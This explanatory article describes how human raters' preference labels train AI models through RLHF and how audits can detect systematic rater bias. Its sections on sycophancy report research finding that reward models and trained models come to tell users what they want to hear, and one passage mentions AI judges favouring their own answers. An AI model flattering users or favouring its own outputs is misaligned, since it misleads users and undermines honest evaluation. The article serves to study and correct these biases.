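# Using Rater Provenance to Detect Systematic Bias in Human Oversight Labels

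## What is rater provenance, and how do labels shape a model?

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge their outputs. A person might mark the better of two chatbot answers, flag a reply as dangerous, or score a summary for accuracy. Each of these judgments is an oversight label if a developer uses it to train, test or monitor a system. The people who give the labels are raters, though many papers call them annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. They often work for a vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters for AI developers, or find the work on an online platform. Rater provenance is the record of who produced a label, through which vendor, with what expertise and under what conditions.

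Interest in such records comes from a worry about errors that developers cannot see. Some errors are random, as when one rater misreads a sentence or another clicks the wrong button, and these tend to cancel across many labels. Systematic bias does not cancel, because it is a departure from the intended standard in the same direction across many labels. If the bias comes from something that raters share, such as their training, employer or lack of medical knowledge, then knowing who gave which label might expose it.

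### From one comparison to a trained model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected labels for an early chatbot. The instructions to raters included an example in which a user asks how to introduce a new dog to their cat. One sample answer claimed that 70% of owners with several pets have trouble between the animals, and recommended feeding the two side by side at every meal. Another recommended introducing them slowly, giving each animal its own safe space, and going to a vet or trainer if serious problems came up. The instructions called the feeding advice incorrect and the statistic made up, and praised the cautious answer.

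Suppose a rater sees these two answers as a pair, without the commentary. Anthropic's interface offered a row of buttons running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Someone who has kept cats and dogs would probably spot the bad advice. Someone who has not, or who earns a fixed sum per task and is reading fast, might well choose the confident answer with a number in it. Either way, the resulting record, called a preference label, contains only the question, the two answers and the choice. Anthropic's team discarded choices at the weakest setting and weighted the rest equally, so a mild preference counted as much as a strong one.

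Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference labels to change a model's behavior. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the now standard three stages used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

In the first stage, raters write good answers, and the developer trains a language model to imitate those answers. InstructGPT's training set for this stage had about 13,000 prompts, the requests users type in. In the second stage, the model generates several answers to the same prompt and raters rank them. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives six to 36 pairs per ranking. The developer uses these pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. In the third stage, the language model answers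 new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting point.

The third stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The reward model replaced the raters, a team of about 40 people, so whatever it had learned from their comparisons shaped the final model. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. But nearly all the same questions about raters arise for any method that trains on human preferences, as Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

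Developers usually fit the reward model with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′))

Here y and y′ are two answers to the same prompt, r(y) and r(y′) are their scores, and P is the probability that a rater will pick y over y′. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts any number into a probability. If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability is 50%. If y scores one point higher, it is 73%, and if y scores two points higher, it is 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

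Training penalizes bad predictions. For each pair, the penalty is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with the natural logarithm. Suppose the rater chose the slow introduction of dog and cat. If the reward model already scores that answer two points higher, the penalty is 0.13. If it scores that answer two points lower, the penalty is 2.13. The training algorithm adjusts the scores to reduce the penalty. Given many labels on one pair, the best-fitting gap between the two scores reproduces the observed split. For example, if 70% of labels favor one answer, the gap is about 0.85.

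The formula has terms for the answers but none for the rater, so a label from a veterinarian counts the same as one from someone who clicked without reading. Differences between raters either average out as noise or end up in r, where nobody can distinguish them from answer quality.

### What the record can contain

The most familiar kind of provenance is a rater's personal background and beliefs, such as age, gender, nationality, education, politics and religion. Expertise should be listed separately, because two people of the same age and country may differ in whether they can check a drug dose or a line of code.

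Provenance also includes the vendor, platform and country a label came through. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a US trade union, says large technology companies subcontract data work through long chains of suppliers and online platforms. The union gives the example of Kirn Gill II, who rates search quality for Google products but works for a vendor, Telus. When several firms are involved, a developer may not know much about the rater.

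Working conditions, starting with the instructions raters receive, are less obvious and can matter more. For one set of labels, Anthropic asked raters to choose the more helpful answer. For another, it asked them to try to provoke bad behavior and choose the more harmful answer, so a rater's choice means opposite things in the two sets. OpenAI's team told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a rater following instructions could rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

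Rater provenance also includes how raters are paid and how fast they work. Anthropic's regular raters came in roughly equal numbers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and Upwork, where hourly pay is easy to arrange. The Mechanical Turk group usually produced 80% to 85% of a week's comparisons, which Bai and colleagues attribute partly to a pay structure that rewarded quick conversations. Earlier tasks might also affect a rater's labels. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that sustained strain, for instance from repeated exposure to disturbing material, shifts what raters prefer.

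Finally, provenance includes whether the rater used an AI tool, and how. A rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice submits a machine-generated label as a human one. Using a chatbot to translate an unfamiliar phrase matters much less, so a useful record would include what the tool was used for.

Public preference datasets contain very little of this information. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, they typically include the prompt, the candidate answers and the choice, often with a timestamp. They sometimes include rater identifiers, but usually omit workload, breaks, earlier content and the log of who received which task. For example, *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes the dataset Anthropic released with its 2022 paper as about 160,000 pairs of dialogue snippets, one accepted and one rejected. Anthropic published information about its raters'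 backgrounds only as a summary table in the paper, so no one can link it to individual labels.

Merging raters' answers makes the gap worse. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that major preference datasets either rely on one rater per comparison or combine several raters' answers into one. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset at first included only the mean of five raters' scores, and a later update added the individual ratings.

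The rater identifier is probably the most important of the missing fields. An arbitrary code number that reveals nothing about the person would be enough to check whether one rater always picks the longer answer, or whether a handful of people produced most of the data. Without it, researchers can't tell whether a thousand labels came from one careless rater or one each from a thousand people.

### Why more raters do not cure a shared lean

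Collecting more labels and taking the majority view works very well against random error, but it can make a shared bias worse. Suppose five raters judge independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 31%, 36% and 17%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. Now suppose the raters share a weakness for confident answers, and on questions like the one about the dog and the cat each is right only 40% of the time. By the same calculation, the majority is right 32% of the time, less often than a single rater. Adding more raters with the same weakness makes the majority even less accurate.

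| Raters per question | Majority correct if each rater is right 70% of the time | Majority correct if each rater is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

Anthropic's project produced roughly this kind of bias. The instructions warned raters that the model invented web addresses and told them that "lying isn't helpful", but raters still often preferred answers with links that did not work. Doubling the number of raters with that habit would only have made the preference look better established.

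Agreement among raters does not reveal the problem either. On a two-way choice, two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of questions. Two raters who are each right only 10% of the time agree on 82%, because they usually make the same mistake. A quality check based on agreement would favor the worse pair. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In this simple model, that figure fits raters who are right 16% of the time as well as it fits raters who are right 84% of the time. Nobody thinks OpenAI's raters were that bad, but the evidence against it has to come from something other than their agreement, such as trusted answers or a comparison with different raters.

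When each comparison has only one label, there is no vote, but the reward model still pools the labels by fitting a single set of scores to everyone's choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a hypothetical example in which 20% of labels come from conditions that make raters 15 percentage points more likely to favor a certain style of answer. The overall preference for that style then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or three percentage points, regardless of how many labels the dataset has. If raters would otherwise have split evenly, the split becomes 53 to 47, and the gap in Bradley-Terry scores grows by about 0.12.

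That is hardly noticeable on one pair. The third stage of RLHF can enlarge it, though, because it trains the language model to produce whatever scores well. In the idealized mathematics, the odds of the favored answer over its rival rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple. Nobody has yet measured how large such effects are in real systems.

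Shared circumstances also make a dataset seem larger than it is. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of variation in labels that lies between clusters of raters who work together, rather than within them. With clusters of n raters, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. If 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200 and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. This value of ρ is also an assumption, since no one has measured it directly among RLHF raters. The correlation makes the average label less certain than the headcount suggests, though it does not itself shift the average.

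These calculations all assume that one answer is right. That seems reasonable for pet advice. Elsewhere, whether it is reasonable depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles: extending the developer's own judgment, supplying evidence, and deciding with some authority on the public's behalf.

### What developers disclose about their raters

For a few years, developers published a fair amount about their raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) gave each of OpenAI's raters a separate profile on a purpose-built website. They also reported the results of an optional, anonymous survey, in which raters were more likely to be White and American. In *LaMDA*, a paper on an early Google chatbot, Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) included demographic tables for the rater pools and acknowledged that the raters might not reflect the user base,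 since people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented.

The InstructGPT paper describes recruitment in more detail. OpenAI found its raters through Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, and screened candidates partly on how often they agreed with the researchers about sensitive content and about which answers were better, with a soft cutoff at 75%. This screening removes careless raters, but it also selects for people who share the researchers' views. OpenAI said it could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. Nineteen raters later answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three quarters were under 35.

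OpenAI's team also ran what amounts to an early provenance test. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and checked how well each model predicted the choices of the group left out. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels were used in training. The small drop suggests that the models did not depend heavily on individual raters' quirks, but it is weak evidence against a bias shared by all the raters, because all five groups were recruited and screened in the same way.

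Anthropic made nearly the opposite choices. It recruited US-based workers, did not filter them on label quality, and relied on spot checks of their writing, hoping that a varied crowd would make up for looser control. Raters agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. Early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, so a few individuals' tastes carried a lot of weight. Anthropic reported paying significantly more than California's minimum wage and published survey results for 28 regular raters and 115 occasional ones. White respondents made up 68% of the regular group and 82% of the occasional group. Like OpenAI's survey, this one was anonymous, so even the company could not have used it to test whether labels varied with background.

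Chalkidis checked the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, against ten questions about how each developer gathered and used human feedback. Nearly all the detail on raters dated from 2022 and 2023. From GPT-4 onward, OpenAI published nothing further on how it hired raters. Meta described screening tests for Llama 2 but gave no headcount or demographics, and its later reports did not cover the subject. Chalkidis found no information on how Google chose raters for Gemma or how Alibaba chose them for Qwen.

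Trade secrecy is one likely reason. Chalkidis emphasizes three others more: reports now concentrate on reasoning and new capabilities, labelling methods may have changed too little to seem worth describing, and developers increasingly train on AI-generated feedback. AI feedback might make human raters less important, but it has not replaced them. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the company's 2025 documentation for Claude 4, which lists data from labelling services and paid contractors among the training material.

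*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on general openness, reports an average of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that drop may come from new indicators and newly included companies.

Developers disclose some information about raters in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released with the model, has a section on crowd workers. ConductAtlas, a website that catalogues companies' policies, reproduces a passage from the card stating that workers on data platforms select preferred outputs, evaluate safety and try to provoke failures, and that Anthropic uses only platforms that share its commitment to fair pay and safe working practices. The passage does not identify the platforms or countries, or give the number of raters. Developers and vendors may well hold much fuller records internally, as OpenAI's system of rater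 profiles suggests it did in 2020, and for most commercial models only they can check labels against those records.

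## When is a difference between raters a bias?

Suppose an auditor finds that one vendor's raters mark twice as many answers harmful as another vendor's. This shows only that the two groups differ. The first group may be overcautious, the second may be careless, or the question may have no single right answer. To call a group biased, the auditor needs a standard that its labels consistently depart from, and the auditor cannot get that standard by comparing the two groups' labels.

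Skipping that step can hurt raters. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) notes that researchers easily attribute disagreement to "bias" when it reflects well-informed but different views. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite research on managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters. Disagreement on that scale more likely meant that the instructions were unclear or that the items gave too little information to judge.

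### One question, two groups, several verdicts

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a question that split raters. A user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. The model replies in one answer that physical discipline is not acceptable, and in the other it starts listing ways to do it.

In a hypothetical example, 100 urban and 100 rural raters compare these answers, and 80% of the urban raters and 40% of the rural raters prefer the refusal. Whether anyone is biased depends on what the developer wanted the labels to measure.

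| Standard | Urban raters | Rural raters |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy: give no advice on hitting animals | 20% wrong | 60% wrong |
| Company policy: answer lawful questions without lecturing | 80% wrong | 40% wrong |
| Veterinary evidence on which answer is more accurate | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence |
| What the product's users prefer | Nobody wrong, but the mix may be | Nobody wrong, but the mix may be |

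For the last row, suppose 20% of the product's users are urban and 80% are rural, and that the raters' views are typical of their groups. Then 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40%, or 48%, of users prefer the refusal. Among the 200 raters the figure is 60%, because half of them are urban. So even though every rater reported an honest preference, most raters prefer an answer that most users would not choose.

### Extension, evidence or authority

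These standards correspond roughly to Coyne's three roles for raters. Coyne works out how a developer should choose, instruct and check raters in each role, and the provenance fields that matter follow fairly directly from that.

In the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to decide. The InstructGPT team described its work this way, writing that it was aligning the model to the researchers' own preferences. Bias here is a consistent departure from what the designers would have chosen. The designers can measure it by labelling some items themselves and using these as gold items (items with a trusted answer), and they can fairly overrule or drop raters who diverge. The most useful records are the version of the instructions each rater saw, the training they had, and their results on gold items. Age or nationality matters only if it helps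 predict who will misunderstand what the designers want. The raters don't need to represent the public, because their job is to apply the designers' judgment.

In the evidence model, raters can tell the designers something the designers don't already know. If the question is whether a drug dose is correct, bias is a consistent departure from the truth, and the designers may be as biased as anyone. The relevant provenance fields are the rater's expertise and whether they had the time and means to check. If the question is whether people find a song lyric offensive, the correct answer is a spread of opinion. A sample is then biased if it gets that spread wrong, so the raters' background and how they were recruited matter much more. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are good, and a majority vote discards the spread, recording only "not offensive" even if 30% of people find the lyric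 offensive.

In the authority model, raters act as a "mini-legislature" that decides what the system should do. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a factual question, but Coyne argues that whether to refuse is a matter for democratic input. A rater's vote can't be wrong in the way a drug dose can, but it must still rest on a reasonable reading of the question. Bias enters through the choice of voters, the counting of votes, or interference by the developer. An auditor would want to know how the developer drew the sample, who declined to take part, and whom the developer later removed and why. The reasons for removal matter because dropping raters for disagreeing with the designers, which is good practice in the extension model, is close to vote-rigging here.

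Real projects mix the models. OpenAI screened candidates for agreement with its researchers, but its screening question about sensitive speech makes sense only if raters know things the researchers don't. Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel. Coyne also criticizes instructions that only tell raters to ensure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take that to mean applying company policy, personal opinion or community standards. The resulting labels mix answers to different questions, so an auditor who finds a gap between groups cannot say what either group has departed from.

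Coyne proposes splitting the judgment into parts. For the pet question, veterinarians could check the facts, trained staff could apply company policy, and a representative panel could decide whether the chatbot should discuss the subject at all. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each part counts.

Another worry is who picks the model, since a developer that chooses extension can classify any public objection as rater error. Coyne accepts that companies have a legitimate say over matters such as tone, and notes that extension at least keeps responsibility with the developer. But Coyne thinks the case for representative input is stronger for high-impact decisions. An auditor can't settle this argument but can insist that the developer state its choice before anyone looks at the gaps.

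### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues examined two public datasets in which several people had labelled each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Leaving aside cases where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

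The researchers read 100 of these split pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Category | What divides raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Two valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
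| Response style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is nicer | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
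| Refusals | Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse vs. refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults | Whether a fault is noticed, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

According to Zhang and colleagues, over 75% of the disagreements involve factors such as style or an underspecified task. In one case, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model described itself in the role of the server, and in the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. It's hard to call a rater biased for preferring either answer.

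These results support a slightly weaker claim than Xu and colleagues' conclusion that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements are pure annotation error. The error category counts faults in the AI's answers, such as invented facts, which some raters miss and others forgive. A disagreement caused by a careless click could be in any category, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs. When three of them independently sorted a fresh set of examples, they agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A preference about style can also still be a bias. If the developer asked for short answers, a rater who always picks the long one is departing from the standard.

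Harvey and colleagues sort label problems by their source, which is more useful for deciding what to do. If raters break the instructions, the developer can retrain them. If the instructions are ambiguous, the developer should rewrite them. If an item contains too little information, the developer should reprocess or drop it. If the answer depends on personal values, the instructions should specify whose values count. The last source is the rater's identity. For example, a chatbot's choice is the wrong kind of label for a study of human preferences, however sensible it looks, and only provenance can reveal that a chatbot made it.

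### One word, several questions

Some gaps between groups appear because raters interpret the same question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable.

Suppose a user writes that their puppy has destroyed a third pair of shoes and they don't know what else to try. One answer explains why puppies chew, another reassures the owner that this stage passes, and a third lists four things to do tonight. Three raters could agree on which answer is the most informative, which is the most comforting and which is the most practical, and still each choose a different one as the most helpful.

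Psychometricians call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different groups. It can produce a large gap even when raters agree about what each answer is like. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another read "helpful" as informative, and everyone else reads it as supportive. On a pair where one answer is clearly more informative and the other clearly more supportive, the groups will differ by 40 percentage points in how often they choose the more informative answer.

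Checking whether raters repeat their own choices won't reveal a difference in interpretation, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking raters how they interpret the criteria, or testing for differential item functioning, in which groups that are alike on the quality being measured respond differently to an item. If two groups want different things, a developer might build a model that adapts to each, but if they have only read a word differently, the developer should fix the question, because a personalized model would preserve the misunderstanding.

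### The bias that everyone shares

All of these methods start from a difference between raters. A bias that every rater shares produces no difference. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, gives a short proof. Write each label as the correct value plus an error common to all raters plus an error specific to that rater. Subtracting one rater's label from another's gives

label A − label B = specific error A − specific error B

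Subtracting one rater's score from another's removes both the correct value and any error the raters share. If the correct score is 4, and two raters give 6.5 and 5.5 because both lean two points too high, they differ by one point. Without the shared lean, they would give 4.5 and 3.5 and still differ by one point. The same is true of the difference between two groups' averages, however detailed the provenance.

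In Gun's study, four AI models read the same excerpts from 15,600 company filings and flagged any filing that stated a numerical limit in a loan agreement. About 5% of the filings that all four models left unflagged did have such a limit. Gun traced all 16 sampled misses to rules the models shared, such as which passages they received, and compares the models to four witnesses who all watched an event through the same window. Human raters who work from one instruction document also share rules, so they can make the same mistakes as each other.

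The best-studied candidate for a shared human bias is a preference for agreeable answers. AI researchers call the resulting model behavior, telling users what they want to hear, sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

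Comparing demographic groups would probably not have exposed raters' bias toward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people on personal conflicts. Participants rated responses that took their side about 9% higher in quality, and no trait the researchers measured, including age, gender, race and personality, significantly changed the effect. Participants called the flattering AI "objective" about as often as the other one. The comparison may exaggerate the preference for flattery, because in the live experiment the other AI was instructed to treat the user's behavior as unjustified and immoral. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a test that included a neutral AI as well as a sycophantic and a challenging one. Of the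 500 people who tried all three, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when raters' preference for agreement ends up in the model. They consider prompts in which the user believes something false, and pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. If P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer, the bias on a prompt is the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs for that prompt. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, a positive average means that the reward model scores agreement higher, and lightly training the language model to increase that reward makes it more sycophantic.

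Counting wins is not enough, because the reward can favor correction on average even when raters prefer the agreeing answer on most pairs. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on each of nine pairs, and 1% of the time on a tenth where the agreement is outrageous. The average reward difference, in log-odds, is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.1, which slightly favors correction.

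To measure how often reward models favor agreement over correction, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the top-scoring answer from increasingly large batches made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

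They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, since that person may share the mistaken belief. If so, the prompt's author would be a valuable provenance field, but only in a dataset where some raters judged their own prompts and others didn't.

The newest evidence suggests that raters' preference for answers that validate the user is a narrower problem than the early work implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded answers in three preference datasets for how far they validated the user. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters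 in five countries to study diverse values. Much of this preference occurred where the user was right.

The datasets diverged when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. For these claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the difference to who the raters were and what each project asked of them, although the conversations differed too. They could separate flattery from deserved agreement only because they had also used an AI grader, checked against human labels, to judge whether each user's claim was valid.

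## How can an audit test whether labels depend on the rater?

Suppose a developer has asked for short answers and suspects that one of its two vendors employs raters who prefer long ones. Vendor A's raters chose the longer answer 58% of the time, and vendor B's did so 66% of the time. The gap could come from the raters, the questions each vendor received, or chance. An audit collects and analyzes labels so that the developer can tell these explanations apart.

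### Designing the comparison

Before looking at the results, the auditor writes down the suspected bias precisely enough that the data could contradict it, such as "When both answers are correct, vendor B's raters choose the longer one more often than vendor A's raters do." The auditor also recodes each preference label as a choice for or against the longer answer. Both steps come first because a dataset with a dozen provenance fields contains hundreds of possible gaps between groups of raters, and some of them will be large by chance.

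The overlap set, which comes next, is a collection of items that raters from both vendors label. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) shows how misleading scores can be when the raters change. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent. One reviewer did all the scoring for the first two months, and then a second reviewer took over about half of each batch. The average score hardly changed, so the agent did not seem to be improving. But the second reviewer scored recordings from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. After adjusting for this difference, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations, nearly all of which had been hidden by the second reviewer's stricter scoring.

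Raters don't all have to label every item, as long as a chain of shared items links them. If rater 2 shares items with both rater 1 and rater 3, the auditor can compare raters 1 and 3 through rater 2. If the two vendors have no labeled items in common, even indirectly through such a chain, the auditor can't determine from the labels whether a vendor's results are unusual because of its raters or its items. Splitting the work into isolated batches, each with its own raters, also makes the data noisier, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026).

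Outside the overlap set, the auditor should assign items to raters at random, because otherwise a difference between items can look exactly like a difference between raters. Suppose that all raters at both vendors choose the longer answer 70% of the time when a user wants an explanation and 50% of the time when a user wants a single fact. If 80% of vendor B's items ask for explanations, its raters will choose the longer answer 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% of the time. If only 40% of vendor A's items do, its raters will choose the longer answer 58% of the time. The mix of items alone would then produce the same gap the developer found.

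In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) studied a hate speech dataset in which Hindu raters appeared to react differently from others to posts full of slang, misspellings or non-Latin characters. When the researchers read the posts, they found that posts of this kind had happened to go to more Hindu raters, who tended to mark them as not hateful. They concluded that the pattern was probably an artifact of who had received which posts. Random assignment makes such coincidences less likely, but the auditor may have to randomize within a language or subject, since raters need to understand what they are judging.

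An overlap set can't show which vendor is departing from the developer's standard, so the auditor adds gold items. Here, these are pairs in which the developer has already decided that the shorter answer is better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato et al., 2025) used this kind of check on an in-house team that rated AI answers. A separate, more experienced team rated a random 210 of the 5,364 answers, and the ordinary raters matched that team's ratings 91% of the time on average. The study also included deliberately spoiled answers and removed raters who repeatedly failed to notice them.

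Trusted scores also help an auditor to distinguish leniency from favoritism. Spiliopoulou and colleagues wanted to know whether AI judges favor their own answers, but their method would work for people too. In simplified form, it is

rater's score = leniency + slope × trusted score + favoritism

where the last term applies only to the kind of answer the rater may favor. Suppose that leniency is zero, the slope is 0.8 and favoritism is 0.25. Given two answers with a trusted score of 0.5, the rater will score the favored one 0.65 and the other one 0.40. Without the trusted scores, the auditor could not tell whether the favored answers were simply better. The method does inherit any bias in the trusted scores themselves.

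Finally, the auditor shows raters some pairs they have already judged, with the two answers swapped. A rater who chooses the longer answer both times probably has a stable preference, while one who chooses the left-hand answer both times may be responding to its position. These repeats also indicate how much disagreement is ordinary inconsistency. If raters reverse themselves on 20% of repeated pairs, 20% disagreement between two raters is not evidence that they hold different views.

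### A model with a term for each rater

Once the labels are in, the auditor needs to account for items and raters at the same time. The usual tool is a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log(P / (1 − P)) = μ + item + rater + group + vendor

P is the probability that a particular rater chooses the longer answer on a particular item. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is 0 when P is 50% and about 0.49 when P is 62%. Each term on the right moves the log-odds up or down.

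| Term | What it measures | What a large value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| μ | The general tendency to choose the longer answer | Longer answers are better, or everyone shares a bias |
| Item | How strongly one pair draws all raters toward the longer answer | The longer answer is better in this pair |
| Rater | One person's lean, compared with similar raters | A personal habit or taste |
| Group | The average lean of raters with a shared background or qualification | A different view, or a different reading of the question |
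| Vendor | The average gap that remains between vendors | Differences in instructions, training, pay or recruitment |

The model is "mixed" because it treats the item and rater terms as random draws from bell curves but gives the difference between the two vendors its own coefficient. It estimates how wide the curves are. A gap between 58% and 66% corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.34, meaning the odds of choosing the longer answer are about 1.4 times as high at vendor B. An auditor who suspects that the gap appears only on medical questions can add a term for the combination of vendor and medical question.

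However, no model can separate the effects of vendor and country if all of vendor A's raters live in Kenya and all of vendor B's live in the Philippines. The auditor would need raters from both countries at each vendor.

The widths of the bell curves give one intraclass correlation for items and another for raters. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of this kind to judgments of whether tweets were sexist, in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*. The variance was 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for raters and 0.30 for the language of the tweet. A logistic model also has a built-in variance of 3.29 for the randomness left over in any yes-or-no answer. The total is 42.85, so tweets account for 79% of the variation, raters 13%, language 1% and leftover randomness 8%.

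Mohammadi and colleagues instead attribute 92% of the variance to the tweets and the other 8% to demographics and residual error. But the 92% includes the differences between raters, and the 8% is only the built-in randomness. The calculation leaves out the raters' demographics, so it can't show how much they matter.

Leaving out the rater term can make group differences look far more certain than they are. When Mohammadi and colleagues fitted a simpler model without terms for individual tweets and raters, all nine demographic coefficients were highly significant. In the mixed model, five of the nine, including those for gender and age, were not significant even at the 10% level. Maurer and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of offensiveness ratings, which had a term for items but none for raters, and found several significant group effects. None of those effects remained significant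 when they added a rater term.

That dataset has about 13,000 labels from 262 people, or roughly 50 each. Without a rater term, the model treats 50 labels from one woman much like one label each from 50 women, so her habits count as evidence about women in general. The loss of significance means that 262 raters were too few to establish a difference between the groups, though the groups may still differ.

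### How many labels is a rater worth?

The same problem affects the two vendors. Suppose that each has 40 raters who give 30 labels apiece, for 1,200 labels per vendor. If every label were independent, the standard error of the eight-point gap would be

√[(0.58 × 0.42 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 1,200] = 0.0197

or about two percentage points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score of about 4.1. If the vendors were really the same, a gap this large would appear by luck only about once in 20,000 tries.

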